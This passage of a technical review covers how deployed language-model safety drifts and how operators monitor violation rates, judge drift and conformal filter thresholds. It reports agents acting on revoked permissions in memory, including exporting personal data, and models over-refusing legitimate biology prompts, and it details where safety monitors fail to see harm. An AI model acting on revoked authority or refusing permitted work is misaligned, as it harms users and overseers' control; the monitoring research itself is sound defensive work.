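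Reward models can also be wrong about how likely a policy is to succeed. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that models that score each step of a solution overestimated the chance of reaching the right answer, especially on harder problems and with weaker policies. An operator who uses such scores to decide which answers to check would therefore check too few of the hard ones.

### Refusals learned from old rules

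Developers also teach models to refuse by training them on examples, which reflect the rules and wording of their time. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a change in such rules. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled such requests. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the response would meaningfully help someone do harm, so the model may give a general summary where it used to refuse. Many refusals learned under the old policy would therefore count as over-blocking under the new one. The model should still refuse a user who states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

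The way users phrase a request can change while the rule for answering it stays the same. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tested groups of paraphrases with the same intent, because a small change of wording can turn an answer into a refusal. A model can therefore respond correctly to last year's phrasing of a question and wrongly to this year's. However, the paraphrases were not dated, so the test measures sensitivity to wording and not the effect of that sensitivity over time.

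An old rule can also persist outside the model's weights. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studied AI agents whose stored memory still contained revoked permissions. When the prompt did not forbid the unsafe action, the agents took it in 81% of trials, and in 94% of those that involved exporting personal data. When the prompt explicitly prohibited the action, they took it in 13% of trials. Most of those cases came from one scenario, deleting backups, and the rate in the other four scenarios was 4.6%. The two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the gap between 81% and 13% does not measure how much a prohibition helps.

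None of these studies tests one fixed model on requests from different dates while judging its responses under both the old and the new rules and counting missed harm and over-refusal separately. An operator with dated prompts and rule versions could run this test. Without it, the claim that a model's refusals become outdated rests mainly on how training works and on related experiments.

### A changed world or a changed model

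Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, trained versions of GPT-2 on data from different years and tested them all on the same material. A five-year gap between training and test data lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by as much as 40 points when the task was to identify a politician's party from a tweet, but by about one point when it was to predict the rating in a Yelp review. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models and the tasks have little to do with safety, but the design isolates the effect of the training data's age.

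*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. OpenAI had updated both models between those dates, so the results show the effect of changing a model and are not evidence that a fixed model decays.

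The study's measurements also drew criticism. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version tested only prime numbers. After testing composite numbers, they concluded that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", the June one nearly always guessed "composite", and the model had not really lost ability. Chen and colleagues added composites in a revised version and still found a large drop. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. The revised study drew its numbers at random, so it included composites with small factors, which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out, and the March model could recognise those divisible by 2 or 5.

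They also objected to the coding test, which counted a program as a failure if the model added any text around it. By that measure, GPT-4 fell from 52% to 10%. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's score instead rose from 52% to 70%. It had become better at writing the code and worse at following the instruction to output nothing else. The update still broke products that ran the output directly.

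Repeating the same prompts is a good way to find out whether a model has changed, provided the tester allows for randomness in the responses. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, compared with 3% to 7% when the same version took the survey twice. If the responses stay the same but violations in live traffic rise, the operator should look for the cause in the requests or the rules.

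Comparisons of model versions need to count refusals of harmful prompts and refusals of legitimate ones separately. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved alike. With 4.7, a measure of how well refusals separated harmful prompts from legitimate ones fell by about 65%, although the refusal rate on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, did not change. The change hurt legitimate users. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors. The paper's harm scale puts refusals in the safest category, so a model can score well by declining to answer.

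The two kinds of change also occur together when an operator updates a model but keeps its old filter. Probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, are particularly at risk. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if, at the old threshold, an update at least doubles or at least halves its false positives. A fall in false positives can mean that the probe's scores have dropped on all responses and harmful ones now pass, so it is not necessarily an improvement.

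## Detecting harmful shifts in live traffic

An operator needs an alarm that goes off when the violation rate rises but not when only the topics change. Several statistical monitors can do this, but most need people to judge a sample of responses, and rare harms require many judgements.

### Changed inputs and repeated tests

A simple monitor compares this week's prompts with those used in testing. With enough traffic, it will nearly always find a difference. In the week before a tax deadline, the rise in tax questions would trigger an alarm even if the chatbot answered them all correctly. If a bank forbade its chatbot to recommend funds, the monitor would miss the change, because customers would keep asking the same questions even though the old answers now broke the rules.

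Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, distinguish harmful shifts, which raise a model's error rate by more than a chosen tolerance, from benign ones. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. When they distorted images of handwritten digits, moving the digits in a random direction looked like the mildest distortion to a person but reduced the classifier's accuracy the most. In a test on photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced performance significantly.

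An operator who tests the violation rate directly is still likely to get false alarms if they keep repeating an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance. Suppose the operator tests each day's responses separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the violation rate stays the same, the chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%.

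Pooling the data makes the daily tests overlap, which slows the buildup of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this by recalculating an ordinary lower bound with a 10% error rate as data arrived. The share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. An operator can divide the permitted error among all the tests, but the usual corrections ignore the overlap and make real changes harder to detect.

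### A monitor for the violation rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor compares two bounds. Before release, reviewers label a fixed sample of responses, and the operator calculates an upper bound U on the baseline violation rate R₀. After release, reviewers label a sample of live traffic. With each new label, the operator updates a lower bound L_t on the running average

R̄_t = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) / t,

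where R_i is the true violation rate when item i arrived. The operator also chooses a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable rise. The alarm goes off the first time that

L_t > U + ε.

The lower bound must be anytime-valid, meaning the probability that it ever exceeds the true running average is at most δ_T. The upper bound only has to hold once, with error probability δ_S, because the baseline sample has a fixed size.

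If the running average never exceeds R₀ + ε, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This is because a false alarm can happen only if L_t was too high at some point or U was too low, and the probabilities of those two errors add up to at most δ_S + δ_T. If δ_S and δ_T are both 0.025, the operator can check the monitor after every label for years and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

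The guarantee holds however the traffic drifts, but it requires independent observations, correct labels and a loss with a fixed range, such as 0 for a permitted response and 1 for a violation. Independence can fail when one user sends hundreds of near-identical prompts, so an operator might sample one response per user. The guarantee covers only false alarms and does not limit how long the monitor takes to detect a real problem.

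An operator can replace U + ε with a fixed limit, such as the largest tolerable harm rate α. The monitor then needs no baseline sample, but it can't detect whether the system has become worse since release.

### Rare harms and long averages

The baseline margin can be too wide for rare harms. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate it, gives

margin = √(ln(1/δ_S) / 2n),

where n is the number of labels. With 10,000 labels and δ_S = 0.025, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. If reviewers found ten violations in the baseline sample, a rate of 0.1%, U would be about 1.5%. The live rate could then rise more than tenfold without an alarm. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million labels.

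Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it doesn't account for how little the labels vary when nearly all of them are zero. An exact binomial calculation for the same ten violations gives a U of about 0.18%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that bounds that adapt to the variance were much tighter and raised alarms earlier. But no formula can make up for a lack of observed violations. If reviewers label 300 responses a week and 0.2% break the rules, they will see a violation about once every 12 days.

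The running average causes a different delay. Suppose 1% of responses break the rules for 90 days, after which the rate jumps to 5%. Reviewers label the same number of responses each day, and the alarm level U + ε is 2%. After k bad days, the running average is

(90 × 1% + k × 5%) / (90 + k),

which passes 2% only when k is greater than 30. The alarm comes later still, because the lower bound also has to pass 2%. If the system had behaved well for a full year before the jump, the average would take more than 121 bad days to cross the line. The monitor therefore reacts most slowly when a system has a long record of good behaviour.

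One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. Tests that start after the jump use data only from bad days. However, this weakens the false-alarm guarantee. False alarms will eventually happen, though the average time to one is at least 1/δ steps if each test has error probability δ. Cumulative-sum alarms, which add up recent excesses over an expected level, involve a similar tradeoff. It seems a good one for an operator who can investigate an alarm within a day, since the alternative may be a month or more of undetected harm.

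### Adding machine labels

A language model can judge thousands of responses for the price of a few human verdicts, but its errors may be systematic. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels. In each period, people label n responses, and an automated judge labels the same n responses plus N others. The estimated violation rate is

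R̂ = η × J_N + H_n − η × J_n.

J_N is the share of the N unreviewed responses that the judge flags. H_n is the share of the n reviewed responses that people find in violation, and J_n is the share of the same n responses that the judge flags. The weight η ≥ 0 controls how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose η is 1 and the judge flags 3.0% of the unreviewed responses. Among the reviewed responses, the judge flags 2.8% and people find 1.9% in violation. The estimate is 3.0 + 1.9 − 2.8 = 2.1%. The judge flags too many responses in both samples, and the subtraction cancels this error. The estimate is slightly above the human figure because the reviewed sample happened to contain a smaller share of flagged responses than the rest of the traffic.

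The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, provided that both samples come from the same traffic and the operator sets η using only earlier data. The monitor calculates its bounds from these estimates, and the limit on false alarms is still δ_S + δ_T. A poor judge can still delay the alarm. With η = 1, the estimate for one period can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which widens the margin. The judge helps only if it reduces the variance enough to make up for this. In an adaptive version, Zhang and colleagues set η according to how closely machine labels matched true labels over the previous 60 steps.

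Their language-model experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from benchmarks that included medical exams and common-sense reasoning. Each step supplied one question with a known answer and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that a larger model had answered wrongly. The true risk crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor that used only true labels raised its alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered monitor, which also used machine labels, raised its alarm at about step 500. Adding machine labels shortened the detection delay of about 250 steps by roughly 12%.

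The choice of judge made a larger difference:

| Model supplying the machine labels | Average alarm with η = 1 | Average alarm with adaptive η |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Step 528 | Step 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Step 519 | Step 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Step 492 | Step 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Step 486 | Step 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | Step 461 | Step 450 |

In separate runs with no harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target, but the default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make every monitor slower. Wrong answers are also far more common than safety violations. If one response in a thousand broke the rules, a person labeling one response per step would find a violation only about once every thousand steps.

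### Monitors that use no new labels

After release, some monitors track a signal, rather than human labels, that should rise with the error rate. Their false-alarm limits depend on how that signal behaves after a shift.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to estimate the deployed model's error on each input. They use labelled baseline data to choose a score above which errors are usually high, then track the share of live inputs flagged for exceeding it. They subtract the share of inputs falsely flagged at baseline to get a lower bound on the true share of high errors. The bound holds only if false flags do not become more common.

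Suppose the error estimator flags 3% of responses at baseline, and two of those three percentage points are false flags. Later it flags 6%. The monitor subtracts two percentage points and calculates that at least 4% of responses are bad, ignoring sampling error. But if the whole increase comes from harmless answers to nurses' new questions about doses, the true figure is still 1%.

Amoukou and colleagues found that their assumption held in only about half of the shifts they tested. In the rest, the excess of false flags was often below one percentage point. That is small for the prediction tasks they studied, but a full point is ten times a harm limit of 0.1%. On artificial shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and about 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, only about 2% of its alarms were false, but it missed more than half of the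 harmful shifts.

Amoukou and colleagues' monitor still raised far fewer false alarms than Detectron, which trains a second classifier to disagree with the deployed one on new data. Across 1,700 samples of 100 observations in which no shift had yet occurred, Detectron raised alarms on 1,126 and the monitor raised none.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses the deployed model's uncertainty as the signal. Its monitor is designed for models that keep adapting to unlabelled data. It needs a weaker assumption than that of Amoukou and colleagues, because errors the signal misses can offset extra false flags. On images with increasing noise, the monitor's bound stayed close to one calculated from true labels, while the assumption of Amoukou and colleagues failed for classification error.

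However, Schirmer and colleagues' assumption failed throughout the test when the model was fixed and the noise was severe. Deployed chatbots usually run on a fixed model. In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the same kind of monitor never raised an alarm during the test, although the true risk had passed the limit. An operator can check the assumption only by collecting the labels that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

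*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that the classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class look the same as before. That assumption would hold if fraud requests became more common but still read like last year's, but not in the earlier example, where fraudulent messages came to resemble ordinary business letters.

None of these monitors can detect when only the rules change, because the prompts, the responses and the model's confidence stay the same.

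### Betting against no change

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach that can detect concept drift. Its main monitor needs true labels, although a secondary one uses only inputs. The main monitor scores how unusual each labelled item is, for example by the size of the model's error, then calculates a p-value, roughly the share of reference items with higher scores. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nobody can expect to profit by betting on the next one.

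The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each p-value before observing it. If nothing has changed, the expected amount after each bet equals the amount before it, which makes the process a martingale. As long as nothing changes, the probability that the money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

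A standard martingale of this kind also reacts to benign shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it behaved much the same under slow harmful drift as under slow benign drift, and that it often missed harmful shifts that began before or soon after monitoring started. The martingale's value can also fall again once the changed data become typical.

Prinster and colleagues reduce the first problem by reweighting the reference items to match the new mix of inputs. An alarm then means either that the correct answers have changed for the same inputs (concept drift) or that the inputs have changed in a way the reweighting can't correct (extreme covariate shift). If the main monitor raises an alarm but the secondary monitor detects no change in the inputs, the cause is probably concept drift. If both detect a change, it is probably extreme covariate shift.

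That diagnosis can still be wrong. In the phone-unlocking example, thieves replace owners but type the same words, so the secondary monitor would detect no change. The operator might then mistake a change in users for a change in the standard.

On medical spending data, a benign change in the population set off the standard martingale monitor but not the weighted one. On three datasets with harmful concept drift, the weighted monitor needed 116 to 190 observations on average to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. When both methods used restarts, the weighted monitor needed 102 to 156 and the sequential test 111 to 193, and on one dataset the two were about equal. The large advantage therefore applies mainly to monitors that never restart. The weighted monitor also reacts to changes in the scores in either direction, so its alarm does not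 show that the violation rate has passed a limit.

The first four versions of the paper left out a condition that its general theorem requires. The condition is that a new observation may depend on which values came earlier, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations. The correction does not affect their experiments, where the condition holds automatically.

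| Monitor | Human labels after release | Main assumption behind the false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes | Reviewed responses are independent and represent the traffic |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few in each period | The same, and reviewed and unreviewed responses come from the same traffic |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | False flags are no more common than at baseline |
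| Schirmer and colleagues | None | Any extra false flags are offset by missed errors |
| Prinster and colleagues, main monitor | Yes | Correct answers stay the same for each input, and the reweighting is accurate |

### Biased samples and late labels

Operators often choose which responses to review instead of sampling at random. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people relabel about 300 items a week. The sample includes items that the judge passed, sent for revision or dropped, and favours newer catalogue entries, where drift is most likely. Reviewers find problems sooner with such a sample than with a random one, but its raw violation rate is not a reliable estimate of the rate across all traffic.

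Suppose 5% of traffic comes from new features, and 4% of that traffic breaks the rules, while only 0.1% of other traffic does. The true violation rate is about 0.3%. If half the reviewed sample comes from new features, reviewers will find violations in about 2% of the sample, and a monitor that compares this figure with a baseline from a random sample will raise a false alarm.

The operator can correct the bias by weighting each group by its share of traffic, as long as every kind of response had a known chance of review. User complaints do not meet that condition, and neither do samples of only the items a filter blocked, since harm that the filter missed could not be selected. Biased samples also undermine prediction-powered monitoring, because the judge's error on unusual items may differ from its error on the rest.

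Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor can work with labels that arrive late, in batches, but a two-week review queue still delays detection by about two weeks. Late labels can also bias the estimate. If reviewers settle easy cases in a day and argue over hard ones for a month, the latest verdicts will cover mostly easy cases. Counting unresolved cases as harmless would make the newest traffic look safest. A better approach is to wait until nearly all of a batch has verdicts before adding it to the running average.

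### When the judge drifts

Many operators use a language model as the judge and only occasionally check its verdicts against human judgments. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human policy as the evaluated cases change. New user behaviour or a revised policy can cause this drift. Rewriting the judge's prompt may fix known failures but cause errors on cases the judge used to handle well.

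The judge can also change without notice, for example when its provider releases a new version. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that an alarm could then come from a change in either the monitored system or the judge. It proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that humans label before monitoring starts. The judge scores these items repeatedly. New traffic cannot affect the items, so a change in their scores means that the judge has changed.

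However, an anchor set cannot detect the kind of drift that *PromptOps* describes, because a fixed judge will keep scoring the old anchors correctly while misclassifying a new kind of fraud. Operators therefore also need fresh human labels from current traffic. Prediction-powered monitoring uses such labels in every period, so if the judge becomes less accurate, the monitoring estimates become less precise but not biased. If a monitor instead treats the judge's verdicts as true, the judge's errors can bias its estimates.

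Human reviewers also disagree with one another, so it is unrealistic to expect a judge to agree with them perfectly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* compares both the judge and each individual reviewer with the majority verdict. The judge fails if its score is more than two standard deviations below the average reviewer's. If it fails, the operator adjusts its instructions, checks the new version by hand before using it, and keeps the old version in case the new one performs worse. If the reviewers disagree widely, this rule would let a fairly poor judge pass.

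### When the rules change

A rule change makes the baseline outdated. A stricter rule can by itself raise measured violations, as in the YouTube example, and set off the alarm. The alarm is useful if it shows that the model breaks the new rule, but it is not evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

If an operator loosens a rule but keeps the old baseline, a rise in real harm can go unnoticed. Suppose the baseline violation rate was 2%, but three-quarters of those violations involved political content that the operator now allows. Under the new rules, the baseline would have been 0.5%. Violations of the remaining rules could triple to 1.5% without reaching the old baseline, let alone the alarm level.

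The operator therefore has to relabel the baseline responses under the new rules, recalculate U and restart the running average on the date the rules take effect. The anchor set also needs new labels, or the operator may mistake a judge that correctly follows the new rules for one that has drifted. Having reviewers judge some current responses under both versions of the rules also helps. If violations rise only under the new version, the rule change is the cause, but if they rise under both, the requests or the model's behaviour have probably changed as well.

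Each restart also raises the risk of a false alarm. Five successive monitors, each with a 5% limit on that risk, can have a combined risk of up to 25%. An operator who expects five rule changes a year, and therefore six monitoring periods, could keep the annual risk below 5% by giving each period a limit of about 0.8%, but each monitor would then need more evidence before raising an alarm.

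## Adjusting safety thresholds as outcomes arrive

Reviewers' verdicts can move the filter's threshold as well as feed an alarm for rising risk. The threshold tightens after a harmful response gets through and loosens after a run of acceptable ones. Conformal methods make these adjustments by formula, and their designers can prove limits on how often the result is wrong.

### Conformal prediction

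A filter can predict a response's harm as a score s between 0 and 1. Reviewers later rate the actual harm R on the same scale, so R − s is the amount by which the filter underestimated it. Conformal prediction uses past values of R − s to find a margin q that a new value will rarely exceed. The operator treats s + q as an upper limit on a new response's harm and withholds the response if that limit reaches, say, 0.5. With q = 0.1, the filter's threshold τ is therefore 0.4.

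To set the margin q, an operator with 99 rated responses who accepts an error rate of α = 5% sorts the 99 underestimates and takes the 95th smallest. If a new response resembles the old ones, its underestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it exceeds q at most 5% of the time. Every released response that reviewers then rate at 0.5 or more is an error, meaning that its harm was above the limit, so such responses should make up no more than 5% of all traffic. The guarantee holds even with a poor filter, but a poor filter needs a wide margin and therefore blocks more than it should. Conformal risk control extends the idea from yes-or-no errors to other bounded losses, such as the severity of harm, as long as tightening the threshold never increases the loss.

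The counting argument holds only if the old and new items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drift breaks this condition. If fraudulent messages have come to read like business letters since reviewers rated the 99 responses, the newest underestimate will probably rank near the top. Even a new prompt template can break exchangeability. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated a threshold on one template with a risk budget of 10%. With that threshold, the risk was 7.8% on a more formal template but 20.3% on one with instructions to reason step by step. Recalibrating on examples from the reasoning template reduced the risk to 6.7%.

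### The adaptive update

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without exchangeability by correcting the threshold after each outcome. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), keeps a working error level α_t, which usually starts at the target α. The margin at time t is the value that a share 1 − α_t of past underestimates do not exceed. Once the outcome is known, the level changes:

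α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the harm was above the limit and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.0095, which widens the margin and makes the filter more cautious. A correct limit raises the level by 0.0005, so it takes 19 correct limits to undo one error.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T items the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

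α_(T+1) − α_1 = γ(Tα − total errors),

and dividing by γT gives

average error − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT).

The level cannot wander far. Below 0, the margin is infinite, an error is impossible and the next update raises the level. Above 1, the margin is minus infinity, an error is certain and the next update lowers the level. No step is larger than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Therefore

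|average error − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT).

This argument doesn't depend on where the items come from, so the bound holds however requests or rules change. The bound does require an outcome for every item.

With a target error rate of α = 0.05, a step size of γ = 0.01 and 10,000 labelled items, the bound is 0.96 / 100 = 0.0096, so the average error lies between about 4% and 6%. Rare harms need far more labels. With a target of 0.001 and the same step size, the operator needs about 100,900 labelled items to reduce the bound to 0.001, and even then the average error could be 0.002, twice the target. Reviewers who label 300 responses a week would take more than six years to label that many.

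The step size causes a second problem at such a low target. A single error would take the level from 0.001 to about −0.009, and each correct limit would add back only 0.00001, so the filter would withhold everything for roughly the next 900 items. A step ten times smaller would keep the level just above zero, but the bound would then need a million labels.

The update works well in tests at ordinary error rates. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices with a 10% error target. During the 2008 financial crisis, predictions for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed with a fixed level, while ACI's error rate over two-year windows stayed near the target. They plotted four of the twelve stocks in their set, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them.

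*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applied both approaches to language models. On data ordered by date or source, a fixed threshold exceeded its risk target in 15 of 25 configurations, while ACI exceeded its target in one. When the researchers moved a threshold to a different dataset, where the model was wrong 40% to 84% of the time, both approaches missed the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. The runs that met it withheld nearly every answer, so adjusting the threshold did not make the inaccurate model useful.

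The step size γ is hard to choose because small steps adapt slowly and large ones make the threshold swing. A later method by Gibbs and Candès, DtACI, runs many step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently performed well. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) instead recalculates all past errors with the newest model, which narrowed prediction intervals by up to about 30%. Its shortcut for this recalculation works only for certain regression models, so it does not apply to a chatbot's filter.

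### What an average can hide

ACI guarantees only an average error rate. A filter can average 5% with an error rate of 1% for nine weeks and 41% in the tenth, or with 1% for nine-tenths of its users and 41% for the rest.

A method can meet a target for long-run average error while ignoring the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that meets a 5% target by using the widest possible margin 95% of the time, when it cannot be wrong, and the narrowest the other 5%, when it is nearly always wrong. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also objects that long-run averages do not ensure reliability at any particular moment.

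An operator can protect groups by setting and updating a separate threshold for each, but each group's bound then depends on how many labels that group has. If a group supplies 200 of the 10,000 labelled items in the earlier example, its bound is 0.96 / 2 = 0.48, and its error rate could exceed 50% without contradicting the guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) briefly reviews more elaborate methods that cover many overlapping groups at once. DtACI has a guarantee for shorter periods, under assumptions about how smoothly the scores are distributed.

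Separate thresholds can also help when nobody adjusts them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studied the calls that AI agents make to outside tools and set a threshold for each role in a call. Violations stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% through nine stages of drift, while a single fixed threshold exceeded the allowed rate. When detector noise was high, recalibrating online roughly halved the remaining violations. The separate thresholds also worked better than the single one on a new set of tools, but the formal guarantee did not apply there because the calibration data came from the old tools.

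### Weighting past prompts by similarity

In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) found little benefit in giving more weight to old prompts that more closely resemble the current one when setting the threshold.

The method represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar topics close together. It gives more weight to past prompts that are closer to the current one. When the current prompt is unlike most past prompts, the method relies more on the latest ones. It then uses the weighted past risks to set q_t, an upper limit on the response's risk. A limit above 0.5 triggers an intervention, such as withholding the response or asking a person to review it. Once the true risk is known, the method applies the ACI update.

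The long-run bound is the one that Gibbs and Candès proved, whatever the weights. The proof uses the weights nowhere. It needs only the two extreme cases, an infinite limit when the level falls below 0 and a limit of minus infinity when it rises above 1, and every weighting scheme treats those cases alike. Weights can therefore matter only over shorter periods. Summing the updates over a window of K items shows what happens there:

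average error in the window − α = (level at the start − level just after the end) / (γK).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, an error rate of 20% over 120 items means the level fell by 0.24. The long-run theorem does not rule out such a fall.

Opoku and Banahene built five artificial streams with abrupt shifts and ran each 30 times with a 10% error target. They compared their method with fixed and rolling thresholds, with ACI on recent windows of several lengths, and with other adaptive methods. The averages over the five streams were:

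| Method | Overall error rate | Error rate in the 150 items after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 66.6% | 80.2% |
| Rolling window, no update | 14.6% | 31.1% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 12.1% | 21.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| ACI with an equally short recent window | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| DtACI | 9.1% | 7.9% |

Removing the update more than doubled errors after a shift. Removing the similarity weights reduced them by about 0.2 percentage points but made the limits slightly looser.

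The streams of real outputs came from small open models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 2,565 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The researchers created shifts by ordering the prompts in blocks, for example by subject or toxicity.

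On the toxicity stream, the error rate after a shift was 9.5% for PromptShift-CRC, 10.0% for ACI with an equally short window, and 9.3% for ACI with the longest window. PromptShift-CRC's similarity weights were nearly uniform. When the current prompt came from the most toxic group, prompts from that group got only 1.03 times as much weight as others. The method's small advantage over short-window ACI therefore came from using more data.

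Opoku and Banahene then made the weighting four times sharper, so that it did pick out similar prompts. This produced no consistent gain either. Of 146 comparisons with ACI at equal strictness, two met the standard for success they had set in advance, and chance alone would produce about three.

One reason is that embeddings group prompts by topic, and topic is a weak guide to the highest risks. Across the four broad MMLU categories, the median risk ranged from 0.10 to 0.55, but the 90th percentile was always between 0.95 and 0.98. A 10% error target depends on the 90th percentile, so knowing the category hardly helped. Concentrating the weight on a few similar prompts also bases the threshold on less data. The method does offer some protection against choosing a bad window length. The best length was short on the artificial streams and long on the toxicity stream, and PromptShift-CRC always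 beat the worst choice.

The MMLU test also shows that a system can meet its error target and still be of little use. Every method met the target, but the limit exceeded 0.5 on at least 99.9% of questions, so the system almost never let the model answer. All these streams are also rearranged benchmarks in which the system learns the risk after every decision, which rarely happens with real traffic.

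### The cost of a tight average

ACI's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T, which is faster than random variation would shrink even with a perfect threshold. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) worked out the disadvantage of such a tight bound when nothing is drifting.

If the target error rate is 5%, a perfect threshold makes about 500 errors in 10,000 independent items, with a standard deviation of 22, and about 50,000 in a million, with a standard deviation of 218. With a step size of γ = 0.01, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps the total within 96 errors of its expected value, however long the system runs. A perfect threshold would almost always stay within that range over 10,000 items, but at the millionth item it would be outside about two-thirds of the time. ACI stays within the range only by moving away from the perfect threshold, tightening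 when chance has produced too many errors and loosening when it has produced too few.

The theorem applies to methods whose average error over T items must always stay within κT^(−β) of the target, where κ is a constant and a larger β is a stricter requirement. It concerns the number of items on which such a method and an ideal threshold differ, with one right and the other wrong. When the data are stationary, learning the threshold from past data already causes on the order of √T differences. If β is at most 1/2, a method can meet the requirement on any data without increasing that order. If β is above 1/2, the number of differences grows at least as fast as T^β. For a million items, √T is 1,000 and T^0.7 is about 16,000, ignoring constant factors. ACI with a constant step has β = 1, and its threshold never settles.

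Making the steps smaller over time helps, but ACI still differs from the ideal more often than necessary. Gui and colleagues achieve the best possible rate with a simpler rule, which uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the next outcome could break the requirement. If one more error would push the average error rate too high, the rule gives the widest possible prediction, which cannot be wrong. If one more success would push the average too low, it gives an empty prediction, which is always wrong. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 items each, the number of departures from the ideal grew at about the predicted rates.

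A safety team doesn't need to make deliberate errors. In a version of the theorem with separate upper and lower limits, the looser limit determines the loss in rate. An operator can therefore hold errors tightly below a ceiling without the extra loss in rate if it lets the average fall further below the target. The stability results apply to stationary data, and Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine them with fast adaptation to drift. An operator who expects the rules to change next month may reasonably accept a fluctuating threshold.

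### Outcomes that never arrive

When a filter withholds a response, users can't complain about it or rate it. The operator doesn't learn whether the response would have done harm, so it can't tell a necessary block from an unnecessary one. If the operator reviews only released responses and updates the threshold only after a review, a filter that becomes strict enough to withhold everything will stay that strict, because there will be no new responses to review.

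Lenders have the same difficulty because they see repayment outcomes only for the loans they grant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that training on accepted cases alone can mislead. In a simple one-parameter example, such training pushes the parameter to the largest value allowed.

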